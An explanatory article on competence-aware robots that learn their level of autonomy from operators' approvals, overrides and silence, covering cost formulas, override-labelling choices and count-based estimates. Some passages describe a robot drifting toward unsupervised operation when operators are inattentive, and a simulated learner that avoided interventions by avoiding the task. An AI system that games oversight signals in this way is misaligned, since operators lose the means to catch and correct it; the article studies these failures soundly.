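# Learning a robot's competence model from human approvals, overrides and interventions

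## What a competence model is and what operators' responses can teach it

A campus delivery robot has to cross streets. At a crosswalk it can stop and ask a person for permission, cross while a person watches and stands ready to take over, cross alone, or let the person drive it across. The best mode depends on the street, its traffic and the person. A competence model is the part of the robot's software that assigns one of these modes to every situation the robot can distinguish. Designers cannot supply the whole model, because nobody can list in advance every crosswalk the robot will meet or know how a particular operator will react there. The robot has to learn much of it from what the operator does when it tries to cross.

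*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses the campus robot to illustrate a framework called competence-aware systems. The same group, based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had introduced the framework earlier that year in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). The fullest account is *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The framework applies to systems that need some human intervention to complete a task, which Zilberstein had called semi-autonomous systems in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The robot's operator, whom the papers call the human authority, is whoever approves its actions, watches it or takes over from it.

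### Levels of autonomy and feedback signals

Levels of autonomy are modes of operation that differ in the work they leave to the operator. With no autonomy, the operator drives. With verified autonomy, the robot proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval before starting. With supervised autonomy, the robot starts without asking, while the operator watches and can take control. Unsupervised autonomy requires nothing of the operator.

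The robot records each response as one of four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override or no response. An approval can be a spoken yes or a press on a touchscreen. An override occurs when a person physically takes control, such as by braking or steering while the vehicle drives itself. Basich and colleagues preferred these simple signals to numerical ratings and full demonstrations because a robot can store each signal compactly and link it unambiguously to what the person intended. The claim that the link is unambiguous is plausible for a spoken no but less so for silence.

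| Level | What the operator must do | Possible signals, 2020 version | Possible signals, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drive | No response | No response |
| Verified | Approve each action before it starts | Approval, disapproval | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | Watch, ready to take over | Override, no response | Override, no response |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No response | Override, no response |

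Verified autonomy is the only level at which the operator responds explicitly to every attempt. A robot under manual control is not carrying out its own plan, so it learns nothing about how the operator would have responded to that plan.

The two versions differ in the last row. In the 2020 version, unsupervised operation involves no human, so an override can occur only under supervision. In the 2022 version, it does not require a human, but one may be present and able to override the system, such as a passenger in a self-driving car who can hit the brake. The authors expect these overrides to be rarer than those under supervision. In their navigation experiment, which simulates a car on a street map of Amherst, they set the probability of such an override to zero, as in the 2020 version.

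The journal version also changes what an approval permits. In the 2020 formulas, an approved action simply runs, but now the operator keeps supervising after approving it and can still stop the robot halfway across the street.

Designers can leave out levels of autonomy. In one of the journal article's test problems, a car edges around a parked truck into the oncoming lane and must make decisions second by second. Basich and colleagues left verified autonomy out of that problem, reasoning that asking for approval before every move would be impractical or even dangerous.

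### A prediction and a permission

For these levels, a competence-aware robot stores a prediction of how the operator will respond and a record of what it is allowed to do.

The prediction is the feedback profile. It covers every situation, meaning a state as the robot represents it together with the action it intends to take, and every level of autonomy. For each combination it gives the probability of each signal:

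$$\lambda(\sigma \mid s, a, l)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $l$ the level and $\sigma$ the signal. At one busy crosswalk under supervision, the profile might assign 0.2 to an override and 0.8 to no response. The full definition also includes the robot's previous level, because an operator who has been watching for a while may be less inclined to override than one who has just started.

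The robot cannot directly observe the operator's true response distribution, $\lambda_H$, so it works with an estimate, $\hat\lambda$, which starts with no information. In the journal paper's experiments, the initial profile assigned equal probability to every signal possible at a given level, so a supervised robot began by expecting an override half the time.

The autonomy profile, $\kappa(s,a)$, is the set of autonomy levels the robot is currently permitted to use in a situation. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues started a simulated campus robot with two permitted levels at crosswalks and doors, no autonomy and verified autonomy, and let it travel unsupervised where there was no obstacle. Some restrictions stay fixed throughout a robot's deployment. For example, a law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, snow may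 interfere with its sensors, or an ethical rule may forbid it to pass control to a drowsy driver. Other restrictions are tentative precautions for the first weeks, and the robot can have them lifted if it asks and the operator agrees.

The feedback profile and the autonomy profile can conflict. If an operator has never overridden the car outside a particular school, the estimated probability of an override there will fall towards zero, but the law may still forbid the car to drive itself past the school. Similarly, the car may be permitted to cross a street under supervision however often operators override it there. An estimate of acceptability belongs in the feedback profile and changes the autonomy profile only through a separate decision.

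### Competence as the cheapest level

In ordinary speech a competent robot is one that does its job well, and much of the machine-learning literature uses the word in that way, as a measure of performance. Basich and colleagues give it another meaning. Competence in a situation is a level of autonomy, namely the level with the lowest expected cost given how the operator really responds:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l \in L} \; q^*\big(s,(a,l);\lambda_H\big)$$

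$L$ is the set of levels, and $q^*$ is the total expected cost of taking action $a$ at level $l$ and then acting as well as possible until the robot reaches its goal. The formula uses the true distribution $\lambda_H$. A robot that has only the estimate $\hat\lambda$ can compute a best guess at its own competence, whose accuracy depends on the accuracy of $\hat\lambda$.

The designers set the costs. In the navigation experiment, the operator's cost is 10 for manual control, 2 for giving approval, 1 for supervising and 0 for unsupervised operation. A refusal adds a penalty of 3. An override adds 10, the same as manual control, on the assumption that the operator then completes the manoeuvre.

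Take the crosswalk again, with an operator who overrides one supervised crossing in five. The cost of the crossing itself is the same whoever is in control, so it drops out of the comparison between supervised and manual crossing:

$$\text{supervised: } 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{manual: } 10$$

Supervision has a much lower cost than manual control. For an override probability $p$ it costs $1 + 10p$, which stays below manual control's cost of 10 until $p$ reaches 0.9. That threshold is odd for a street, because it means the robot should keep trying under supervision even if the operator has to stop it eight times in ten. The threshold is this high because the penalty covers the operator's work but not the danger of a late override. A designer who worried about that danger might set the penalty at 30, and manual control would then have the lower cost once $p$ passed 0.3. The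 robot can learn $p$ from the operator's responses, but not the costs, and it needs both to choose a level.

It also matters that $q^*$ counts every cost up to the goal. Suppose the operator refuses requests as often as they override, one time in five. Verified autonomy then seems to cost $2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2.6$, slightly less than supervision. But after a refusal, the robot still has to cross the street. If it responds by handing over control, it incurs the manual driving cost of 10 in a fifth of cases, which raises the expected total to 4.6. A robot that compared only the immediate costs would pick the wrong level.

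Where overrides cannot occur, unsupervised crossing has no operator cost and no penalty. Read literally, the formula would therefore select it at every crosswalk unless the robot's own model of the street penalises failure. The model in the navigation experiment has no such penalty at intersections, where every manoeuvre is assumed to succeed. Yet the right level in the experiment is still "no autonomy" wherever the simulated operator would object, so the minimum is best read as running only over the levels the operator would accept. The small difference between the two versions matters here, because a passenger's objection counts as a cost if they can override an unsupervised car, but has to enter through the autonomy profile if nobody can.

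The same arithmetic shows that neither of the two middle levels is best when an operator always responds the same way. If the operator always lets the robot cross, supervision costs 1 and crossing alone costs 0. If the operator always steps in, supervision costs 11 and manual control costs 10. Asking for approval costs more than supervision in both cases. An appendix to the journal paper confirms this for the paper's own tests: given perfect knowledge of the operator's responses, verified or supervised autonomy is never the best level in any simulated situation. In those tests, asking and being watched are useful mainly while the robot is still learning what the operator will accept. Supervision can be the best permanent arrangement when an operator's responses vary, as with the one who overrides a fifth of the time, provided that the operator will not let the robot cross alone.

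### What the planner does with the estimates

A planning algorithm uses the feedback profile to choose routes and actions as well as levels. It treats each possible signal as a separate branch. Under supervision, for instance, the robot carries out its action if the operator doesn't respond, and ends up wherever the operator takes it if there is an override. The algorithm weights these outcomes by the probability of each signal.

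An error in the profile can therefore do harm even when it doesn't change the choice of level. A new robot that expects an override half the time estimates the cost of a supervised crossing at 6, when the true cost for the operator above is 3. Supervision is better than manual control at either cost. But if a detour around the crosswalk adds 5 to the cost of the rest of the route, the new robot will take the detour, and while it does, it will get no responses at the crosswalk that could correct its estimate. The proof that the framework converges on the right levels doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every situation keeps receiving feedback. In simulation, a car with a learned profile also came to avoid streets where it would have needed much help, though it had better evidence for doing so.

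The planner learns two things from operators' responses: the feedback profile and where operators tend to take the robot once they have control. Basich and colleagues point out that if both were known in advance, only an ordinary planning problem would remain. They assume that the rest of the model is already good enough. In particular, the robot must predict the effects of its own actions accurately enough wherever the operator would let it act alone. The framework treats approvals and overrides as evidence about what a person will accept and does not use them to correct these predictions.

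### The competence of two parties

Since $\lambda_H$ appears in the definition, competence depends on the operator as well as the robot. If a second operator takes charge of the same robot at the same crosswalk and overrides 19 in 20 supervised crossings, the cost of supervision becomes 10.5 and the robot's competence drops to no autonomy, although its sensors, motors and software are unchanged. Basich and colleagues write that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". An operator who understands the robot badly can leave it with a lower competence than one who knows its limits precisely.

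There are two reasons for defining competence this way. It avoids picking an arbitrary score above which a robot counts as competent, and it lets the robot account for dangers it cannot perceive. An operator may see black ice on the pavement, or know that fog hides an obstacle. A robot that predicts the override will behave properly even if it has no representation of ice and doesn't know why the operator objects.

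*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats a software agent's autonomy as a design decision that need not follow its capability. Developers can have a capable agent stop regularly for feedback, and let a weaker one act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A competence-aware robot also separates autonomy from capability, but its level of autonomy depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the designer's decisions.

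The argument from black ice depends on an operator who sees more than the robot does. The paper assumes that the operator understands the robot well enough to prevent any action it cannot carry out. When that assumption fails, the robot can learn to act with too little supervision. An operator who trusts the robot too much, or who is looking at a phone, produces few overrides. The feedback profile then records a low probability of objection, and the level of autonomy that the robot computes as optimal moves towards unsupervised crossing. The robot cannot use these signals to distinguish this operator from one who watched closely and found no fault. Only the robot's own model of what can go wrong, or a fixed restriction in the autonomy profile, can prevent the unsupervised crossing.

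The basic framework also assumes a single operator who responds according to fixed probabilities and usually gives the same answer to the same situation. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, Basich's 2023 dissertation, relaxes some of these assumptions. One extension covers several different operators, and another covers feedback that people give in anticipation of what the robot is about to do.

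### Earlier work on adjustable autonomy

Grading automation is a much older idea than this framework. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-level scale as the canonical example. Adjustable autonomy involves moving along such a scale while the system is running. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines it as a system varying its own autonomy and transferring decisions to others, typically human users, in key situations. AI agents that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf have lately revived the question of when to act, ask, wait or hand over, and Mirsky and colleagues note that this is an established problem.

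Early answers were mostly rules for a single handover. As Scerri and colleagues recount, one approach gave the decision to the human whenever the human's deciding had the higher expected utility. Another did so whenever the machine's uncertainty was high, and others were based on how much harm a mistake could do. Later work on variable autonomy, in which robots switch between levels of autonomy on demand, addressed who should have the right to switch. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) distinguishes systems in which only the operator changes the level from mixed-initiative ones, in which the robot can too. In a competence-aware system, the planner selects the level for each action, within the limits of the autonomy profile, using a learned prediction of how the operator will respond.

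Learning from operators' answers has a precedent in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for researchers at a University of Southern California institute around 2000. In the first version, each assistant, called Friday, asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, one for choosing the action and one for deciding whether to act without asking. Early tests went well, but Friday sometimes waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room, so the developers added a five-minute limit, after which it acted alone. In daily use, one Friday then cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly applying a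 rule it had learned.

The developers replaced the trees with a planner that weighed penalties for error, delay and interruption, and that version made thousands of decisions over several months. They concluded that the trees had learned from users' answers without any explicit account of how bad a mistake would be, and that learning this from answers alone would have taken a very large amount of data. The competence formula takes the probabilities from responses and the penalties from designers. This deals with the 50 postponements but does less to prevent errors like the cancelled meeting, because a feedback profile built on a handful of responses can generalise as badly as Friday did.

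## Turning approvals, overrides and silence into labelled data

A delivery robot that crosses streets under supervision gets much of its evidence from brake presses halfway across and from crossings where nobody intervened, whereas Friday, the meeting assistant, learned from answers to direct questions. Before the robot can estimate how acceptable a crossing is, its designers have to decide what each of these events is an example of. Basich and colleagues treat a feedback signal as a label on the state, action and level of autonomy that produced it. It is easy to tell what an approval labels, because the robot has just asked about a particular action. It is harder with an override, which comes some time after whatever provoked it, and with silence, which can have several causes.

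### What one record contains

A usable log has one record for each attempt. For a crossing that the operator stopped, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the robot needs it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Light traffic, poor view | Together with the intended action, it makes up the situation |
| Intended action | Cross | Operators can object to waiting as well as to going |
| Level of autonomy | Supervised | Silence has a different meaning at each level |
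| Previous level | Verified | An operator who has just been watching may respond differently |
| Signal | Override, by braking | This is the label |
| Operator | A | Two people may respond differently to the same crossing |
| Times | Left the kerb at 14:02:10, override at 14:02:17 | The cause of an override lies somewhere before it |
| Outcome | Operator drove the robot back to the kerb | The planner has to predict where an override leaves the robot |

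Nobody can interpret a missing response without knowing the robot's level of autonomy at the time. If designers pooled supervised crossings with ones the robot made alone, the robot would count silence as acceptance even when no one was watching.

The signal field should also record the kind of override. On a prototype self-driving car, Basich and colleagues registered an override whenever the safety driver braked or accelerated. If the log records only "override", a reader can't tell whether the driver wanted the car to hold back or to go ahead, which are nearly opposite corrections.

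It also helps to store state features that the planner doesn't use. In the group's simulated navigation problem, the car recorded the weather, the time of day and whether another car was behind it, although its original planning model used none of them. Such features are easy to store, and nobody can reconstruct them months later when an operator's overrides turn out to depend on them.

Each record should cover a whole attempt rather than a single control step, because counting steps overstates the amount of evidence. A robot that logs ten times a second records a twelve-second crossing as 120 rows. If the operator stops it at the end, the log holds 119 silent rows and one override, and a naive count puts acceptance above 99%, even though all 120 rows came from one person's judgement of one crossing.

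### What each signal supports

When operators approve an action, they judge a plan from the robot's description of it and from how the street looks before the robot moves. Their approval doesn't cover how well the robot then carries out the plan or what happens on the street afterwards. If the operator keeps supervising, a single crossing can produce an approval and then an override. The override doesn't cancel the approval, so the robot should store two linked records, one for the proposal and one for the supervised crossing. It should also record when it asked and when the operator answered, because the traffic may have changed if the reply took twenty seconds.

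A disapproval shows just as clearly what the operator wants, but it leaves the outcome field empty because the robot stays at the kerb. Disapprovals alone therefore don't show whether an operator is refusing dangerous crossings or harmless ones.

An operator who overrides a robot is judging behaviour that is already under way. The record supports only the claim that, at that moment, this operator preferred their own control to what they expected the robot to do next. It does not show that the robot's action was wrong or that the operator's was better.

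*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's takeovers. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse at any time. The study produced 24 runs, with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded time steps. The researchers also trained a reference controller for each task, which let them estimate how many steps would remain to the goal after any action.

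By that measure, the average takeover action led to a path about 3.2 times as long as the best available action did, compared with 1.9 times for actions in full human demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the person moved the arm further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A robot should therefore treat an override as evidence of what the operator will accept, but only as weak evidence of what the robot should have done instead. The feedback profile needs only the first kind of evidence. However, the planner also predicts where operators take the robot, and it should base that prediction on recorded outcomes rather than assume that operators always finish the manoeuvre well.

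Silence can be informative because an operator who could have stepped in chose not to. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) give the example of a household robot loading a dishwasher. If its owner takes over only when something is going wrong, the stretches without a takeover show that the robot's actions were good enough. They note that earlier methods also used this signal. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treated takeovers as explicit feedback and silence as implicit feedback, and used the actions that people let pass to constrain the robot's estimates of how bad each action is.

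Acceptance is only one explanation for silence. The operator may have been inattentive, may have noticed a problem just as the robot reached the far kerb, or may have disliked the crossing but not enough to reach for the controls. All of these crossings count as clean runs, so "clean run" should mean only that a supervised attempt ended without an override. The robot can narrow the possibilities by recording whether the operator was facing the screen and by setting aside crossings too short for anyone to have reacted.

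The value of a clean run also depends on what the operator would have stopped. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, compare two extremes. If a supervisor intervenes on every action that differs from the best one, only one way of behaving avoids intervention, and silence is strong evidence that the robot is doing the task well. If the supervisor intervenes on a single disastrous action, a great many behaviours avoid intervention and some of them are useless. The paper measures this by the range of quality left among the behaviours that draw the fewest interventions:

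$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in D_{\min}} \langle d - d',\; r^* \rangle$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the set of those behaviours. Each behaviour $d$ is a list of how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there, and $r^*$ is the true reward, which the robot does not know. All robots that avoid interventions perform about equally well when the gap is small, but when it is large, silence is not enough to determine how well a robot is behaving.

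In the paper's main example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander from descending too fast near the ground. A learner that tried only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground altogether. A delivery robot that waited at the kerb all afternoon would also have no interventions on record. Its log therefore has to separate "wait" runs without interventions from "cross" runs without interventions. It should also record the operator's instructions, because silence from someone told to prevent collisions is weaker evidence than silence from someone told to stop anything they dislike.

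### When people take over

Suppose the robot leaves the kerb and the operator takes over seven seconds later. To decide which part of those seven seconds the override refers to, a designer needs some idea of why people take over when they do. Much existing work assumes that operators react to what the robot is doing at that moment.

Korkmaz and Bıyık use a probit model, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no choices:

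$$P(\text{override} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_h$ is what the operator would do in the robot's place. The middle term is the value the operator expects from the robot's next action. It depends on $\hat\pi$, the operator's mental model of the robot, because the operator of a moving robot has to decide whether to take over before seeing that action. The constant $c$ represents the effort of taking over. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability.

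The meaning of silence depends a good deal on the effort term $c$. Suppose the operator thinks their own action would be better than the robot's by 1.5. With $c = 1$, the probability of an override is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 0.69. If the same operator has a clumsier handset, so that $c = 3$, the probability falls to $\Phi(-1.5)$, or about 0.07. The log will then contain many more runs without an override, even though the operator's opinion of the robot hasn't changed.

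Ten people tested the model by supervising a physical arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, replace the smooth curve with a threshold:

$$P(\text{override} \mid s) = \begin{cases} 0.95 & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_r) + m \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

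The simulated operator compares its own action, $a_h$, with the robot's, $a_r$, using a reference value function $Q_{\text{ref}}$, and usually steps in if the robot's is worse by more than a margin $m$. It typically follows this rule with probability 0.95, so it misses some bad actions and stops some good ones. The paper shows that the timing of overrides carries information. On a task where a simulated hand rotates a pen, robots that learned from this rule's overrides scored 78 on average, while those whose simulated operator intervened at random averaged 35. But the paper acknowledges that the rule may not describe real people well.

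Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the assumption against their recordings. At each time step they compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action. The ratio was nearly the same at moments when people took over as at moments when they didn't. The two differed in how much progress the arm had made over the preceding steps. People tended to take over after its progress had levelled off or gone into reverse, at a point where the latest action was no worse than usual. The study turns this into a rule for the probability of an override at time $t$:

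$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}), \qquad P(\text{override at } t) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t < \delta \\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of a state to the reference controller. Because the tasks give a reward only on success, this value indicates how close the goal is, and the change $\Delta_t$ measures recent progress. The window $k$ is the number of steps over which the operator judges progress, and $\delta$ is the smallest change in value that counts as adequate. The operator steps in with probability $\alpha$ when progress falls short and $\beta$ otherwise. The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose one setting for all participants and tasks. The best fit was $k = 9$, $\delta = -0.158$ and $\alpha = 0.599$.

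Because its threshold is negative, the fitted rule is narrower than the study's summary that people intervene when progress stalls. An arm that stands still has a change in value of zero, which is above −0.158, so the rule doesn't count it as stalled. The arm has to lose a lot of ground. With the study's discount of 0.99 per step, a fall in value from 0.60 to 0.44 means that the goal has gone from about 51 steps away to about 82 within nine steps, which seems more like the result of a dropped object than of hesitation.

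The researchers compared three methods of predicting takeovers, using recordings held back from the fitting. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the method predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Recent progress is poor | 0.175 | 0.606 |

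The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicts do not happen. It describes what tends to come before an override but is too weak to identify the cause of a particular one. It did better as a stand-in for people in simulated experiments. Six learning methods ranked in the same order by final success whether they were supervised by four people or by simulated operators following the progress rule.

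The result may not carry over to a street. The study's protocol had participants step in when they judged that the arm was failing or making too little progress, which may have produced part of the pattern. Nothing in the simulation could hurt anyone, so people had time to wait and see. The comparison also used a rule like the one in *RLIF*, not the probit model, which has an effort term and a mental model. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge the same gap in their own work. Their model uses only the current state, and they note that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

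Both accounts are probably right some of the time at a crosswalk. An operator who sees a van speeding towards the robot will react to what the robot is doing at that moment, while one who has watched the robot edge back and forth in the middle of the road has been losing patience for a while.

### Which moment an override labels

Luo and colleagues put a penalty of −1 on the step just before an override and 0 on every other step. They accept that the mistake may come earlier. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, when the car should have avoided getting into that position. A one-step label is enough for their method because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the override.

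A feedback profile has no such mechanism of its own. If the robot plans second by second, its planner can still factor the expected cost of later overrides into the decision to leave the kerb. A robot that treats the whole crossing as one action cannot do this, so the label has to be attached to the right situation from the outset. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action may draw no override and yet lead to states where one is unavoidable. Leaving the kerb is often such an action. If each step were labelled separately, all the overrides could be recorded in the middle of the road and none at the kerb.

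The progress rule suggests labelling a stretch of time. If people respond to progress lost over several steps, no single step caused the override, and the robot should not count the silent moments just before it as accepted.

In some systems, the operator can override the robot before anything has gone wrong, so the states to label as bad come after the override. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes this possible by showing the operator a forecast of the robot's path. The method then copies the operator's preference onto the next $L$ forecast states, assuming that the robot would have kept doing the same thing and that the operator would have made the same correction. If $L$ is too small, the copies miss the dangerous states, and if it is too large, they include states where the operator would have done something different. Choosing the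 length of a backward window involves the same trade-off, since a short window can miss the cause of the override and a long one labels as bad moments that the operator was happy with.

Data recorded just as a person takes over from a robot are unreliable. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained shared controllers on fleets of up to 96 robots. In the first stage, operators took over when a robot needed correcting, and the log marked every frame as human or robot control. The team used only stretches of about a second in which every action was the human's. It also discarded the first few stretches after each switch, to limit the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements as people took the controls. In a later stage, operators only marked whole attempts as successes or failures. To find out what had led to a failure, the software looked at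 up to three seconds of data ending a third of a second before the recorded end, because the operator might have signalled the failure late. The team designed these filters for copying good actions, but a competence model faces the same problem, because the state at the instant of a button press is a poor guide to what the person was responding to.

On some crossings, these choices lead to different labels. Suppose the robot leaves the kerb in light traffic with a clear view. Three seconds later, two vans turn into the street and the sensors register heavy traffic. The robot slows and stops in the middle of the road, and the operator takes over seven seconds after it left the kerb. The override counts as evidence against the robot's competence in heavy traffic if the label goes on the last moment before the takeover or on the three seconds before it, but against its competence in light traffic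 if the label goes on the moment of departure.

The better choice depends on which decision the label will inform. The campus robot decides at the kerb whether to cross and at what level, and it will next face that decision when a street looks as this one did at departure, so the label should go on the departure. The override then counts against crossing in light traffic, even though the two vans arrived later. This is partly fair, since vans do turn into quiet streets and a prediction for light traffic should allow for that. For a car that makes a new decision every second, labelling a short window before the override would be better. As long as the log keeps the times and sensor readings, designers can relabel it later.

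### Overrides for other reasons

An operator can take over from a robot that is acting correctly. Basich and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is behind a parked truck, waiting for oncoming traffic to pass before it overtakes. Waiting is safe, but another car has come up behind, and the person in the self-driving car takes control because of the social pressure. The planner doesn't represent the car behind because that car doesn't affect whether overtaking will succeed. The robot therefore sometimes receives an override and sometimes silence for the same wait in what it represents as the same state.

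In this case, the label applies to the action "wait". If the log recorded only that the operator took over near the truck, the car might wrongly infer that the operator doubts its ability to overtake, when the operator wanted it to overtake sooner.

The group simulated several operators of this kind. A cautious one took over in snow or on rainy nights, although the weather had no effect on the simulated car. A conscientious one took over when the car was holding up traffic. When the car's model left out the features that prompted the overrides, the car learned to hand over control in a large share of situations, including some it could have managed under supervision or alone.

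Real drivers' overrides may be no easier to explain. On the prototype car, the researchers correlated two safety drivers' overrides with each of the eleven features in the car's model. The strongest correlation was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, so no single feature accounted for more than about 30% of the variation in either driver's overrides.

Overrides that have nothing to do with the robot's ability are still worth keeping, because the feedback profile predicts what the operator will do. Someone who overrides the robot today because a car is waiting will probably do so again tomorrow, so the override is good data for the profile, but the record needs to include the waiting car as a feature. The same override is almost no evidence of whether the robot can handle the manoeuvre. A record can serve both purposes if it has a field for the reason, which the operator could fill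 in with a tap once the robot is safely across. Random slips are a separate problem, because no added feature will explain them.

Deleting every example the model predicts poorly would be worse, because in a competence log those examples may include the override where the operator saw black ice. Yu and colleagues filter out the training examples their controller fits worst, after finding a tail of 5–10% with unusually high error, but they warn that a large error does not by itself make the human's action incorrect.

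### A log of supervised crossings

Suppose that the campus robot has spent its first weeks crossing streets under the supervision of one operator. It describes each street by two features, traffic and view. The numbers are invented, but a small deployment could easily produce a log like this:

| Traffic | View | Supervised crossings | Overrides | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear | 20 | 1 | 19 |
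| Light | Poor | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy | Clear | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Heavy | Poor | 0 | – | – |

Each crossing counts once, however long it took, and its row depends on the robot's sensor readings as it left the kerb. The table leaves out crossings the operator drove and requests the operator approved or refused. It includes every override, whatever the reason.

The override in the first row is the one with the two vans. If the designers had labelled the moment of takeover instead, the first row would show 19 crossings and no overrides, and the third would show six crossings and one override. The totals would still be 29 crossings and three overrides, but heavy traffic would no longer be free of overrides.

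The second row depends just as much on the reasons for the overrides. If the operator stopped one of those two crossings only because a cyclist was waiting behind the robot, only the other reflects doubt about crossing with a poor view. The table does not distinguish between these two reasons.

The last row is empty because the operator has not yet had a chance to accept or stop a supervised crossing in heavy traffic with a poor view. This is different from a row that records crossings but no overrides. The robot may never have encountered these conditions together, or its planner may have predicted trouble and chosen another route.

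## Estimating acceptability by counting

The simplest way to turn the log of supervised crossings into a feedback profile is to count. For each situation and level of autonomy, the robot divides the number of times it received a signal by the number of responses of any kind:

$$\hat\lambda(\sigma \mid s,a,l) = \frac{n_\sigma(s,a,l)}{n(s,a,l)}$$

This is the frequency estimator. Service robots have used similar counts to plan routes. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), each robot logged how long every trip between neighbouring points on its map took and whether it succeeded. Its planner turned the log into probabilities and favoured direct connections that were quick and had rarely failed.

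Under supervision the only two signals are override and no response, so the override rate determines the rate of no response. In the campus robot's log, the override rate is 1/20 = 0.05 in light traffic with a clear view, 2/4 = 0.5 in light traffic with a poor view, and 0/5 = 0 in heavy traffic with a clear view. In heavy traffic with a poor view it is 0/0, which is undefined.

The planner will treat the estimate of zero as certainty that the operator won't override. With the navigation experiment's costs, a supervised crossing in heavy traffic then has an expected cost of 1 + 0 × 10 = 1, and raising the override penalty from 10 to 1,000 would not change it. But an operator who overrides one crossing in five will still allow five in a row about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

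The planner cannot compute a cost from an undefined rate. Software often replaces a missing value with zero, which here would make the robot most confident where it has no experience.

### Adding one to each count

A common repair is to pretend that the robot received each possible signal once before its first crossing. With $m$ possible signals at a level, the estimate becomes:

$$\hat\lambda_{+1}(\sigma \mid s,a,l) = \frac{n_\sigma(s,a,l) + 1}{n(s,a,l) + m}$$

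Under supervision, $m = 2$, so the four override rates are now 2/22 = 0.091, 3/6 = 0.5, 1/7 = 0.143 and 1/2 = 0.5. Heavy traffic with a clear view no longer looks safer than light traffic with a clear view, and the cost of supervising a crossing in heavy traffic with a clear view is 2.43 instead of 1. The untried situation starts at 0.5, as in the uniform profile that Basich and colleagues gave their simulated cars.

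Adding the ones assumes a prior under which every override rate is equally likely for the operator. The added ones matter most when the count is small or the true rate is close to zero. Even after 20 crossings, they nearly double the first row's estimate, from 0.05 to 0.091.

The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the signals. If they follow the earlier advice and record braking and accelerating as separate kinds of override, there are three possible signals, two of which are overrides. The estimated chance of an override then rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the untried situation, and from 0.143 to 0.25 in heavy traffic with a clear view, even though the operator hasn't done anything differently. It is safer to smooth the total number of overrides first and divide them by kind afterwards.

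Smoothing gives the same 0.5 to a situation with four crossings and to one with none. To tell the two situations apart, the robot has to store the amount of evidence along with the estimate.

### An interval for a small count

A confidence interval shows which override rates are compatible with a count. For small counts the usual choice is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines it as the set of rates that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. For $k$ overrides in $n$ crossings, the limits of a 95% interval satisfy:

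$$P(X \ge k \mid n, p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad\qquad P(X \le k \mid n, p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

$X$ is the number of overrides that an operator with the given override rate would make in $n$ independent crossings. If there were no overrides, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $p_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 0.522 for five crossings.

| Traffic | View | Overrides / crossings | Raw rate | Add-one rate | Exact 95% interval |
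|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear | 1 / 20 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.001 to 0.249 |
| Light | Poor | 2 / 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.068 to 0.932 |
| Heavy | Clear | 0 / 5 | 0 | 0.143 | 0 to 0.522 |
| Heavy | Poor | 0 / 0 | Undefined | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

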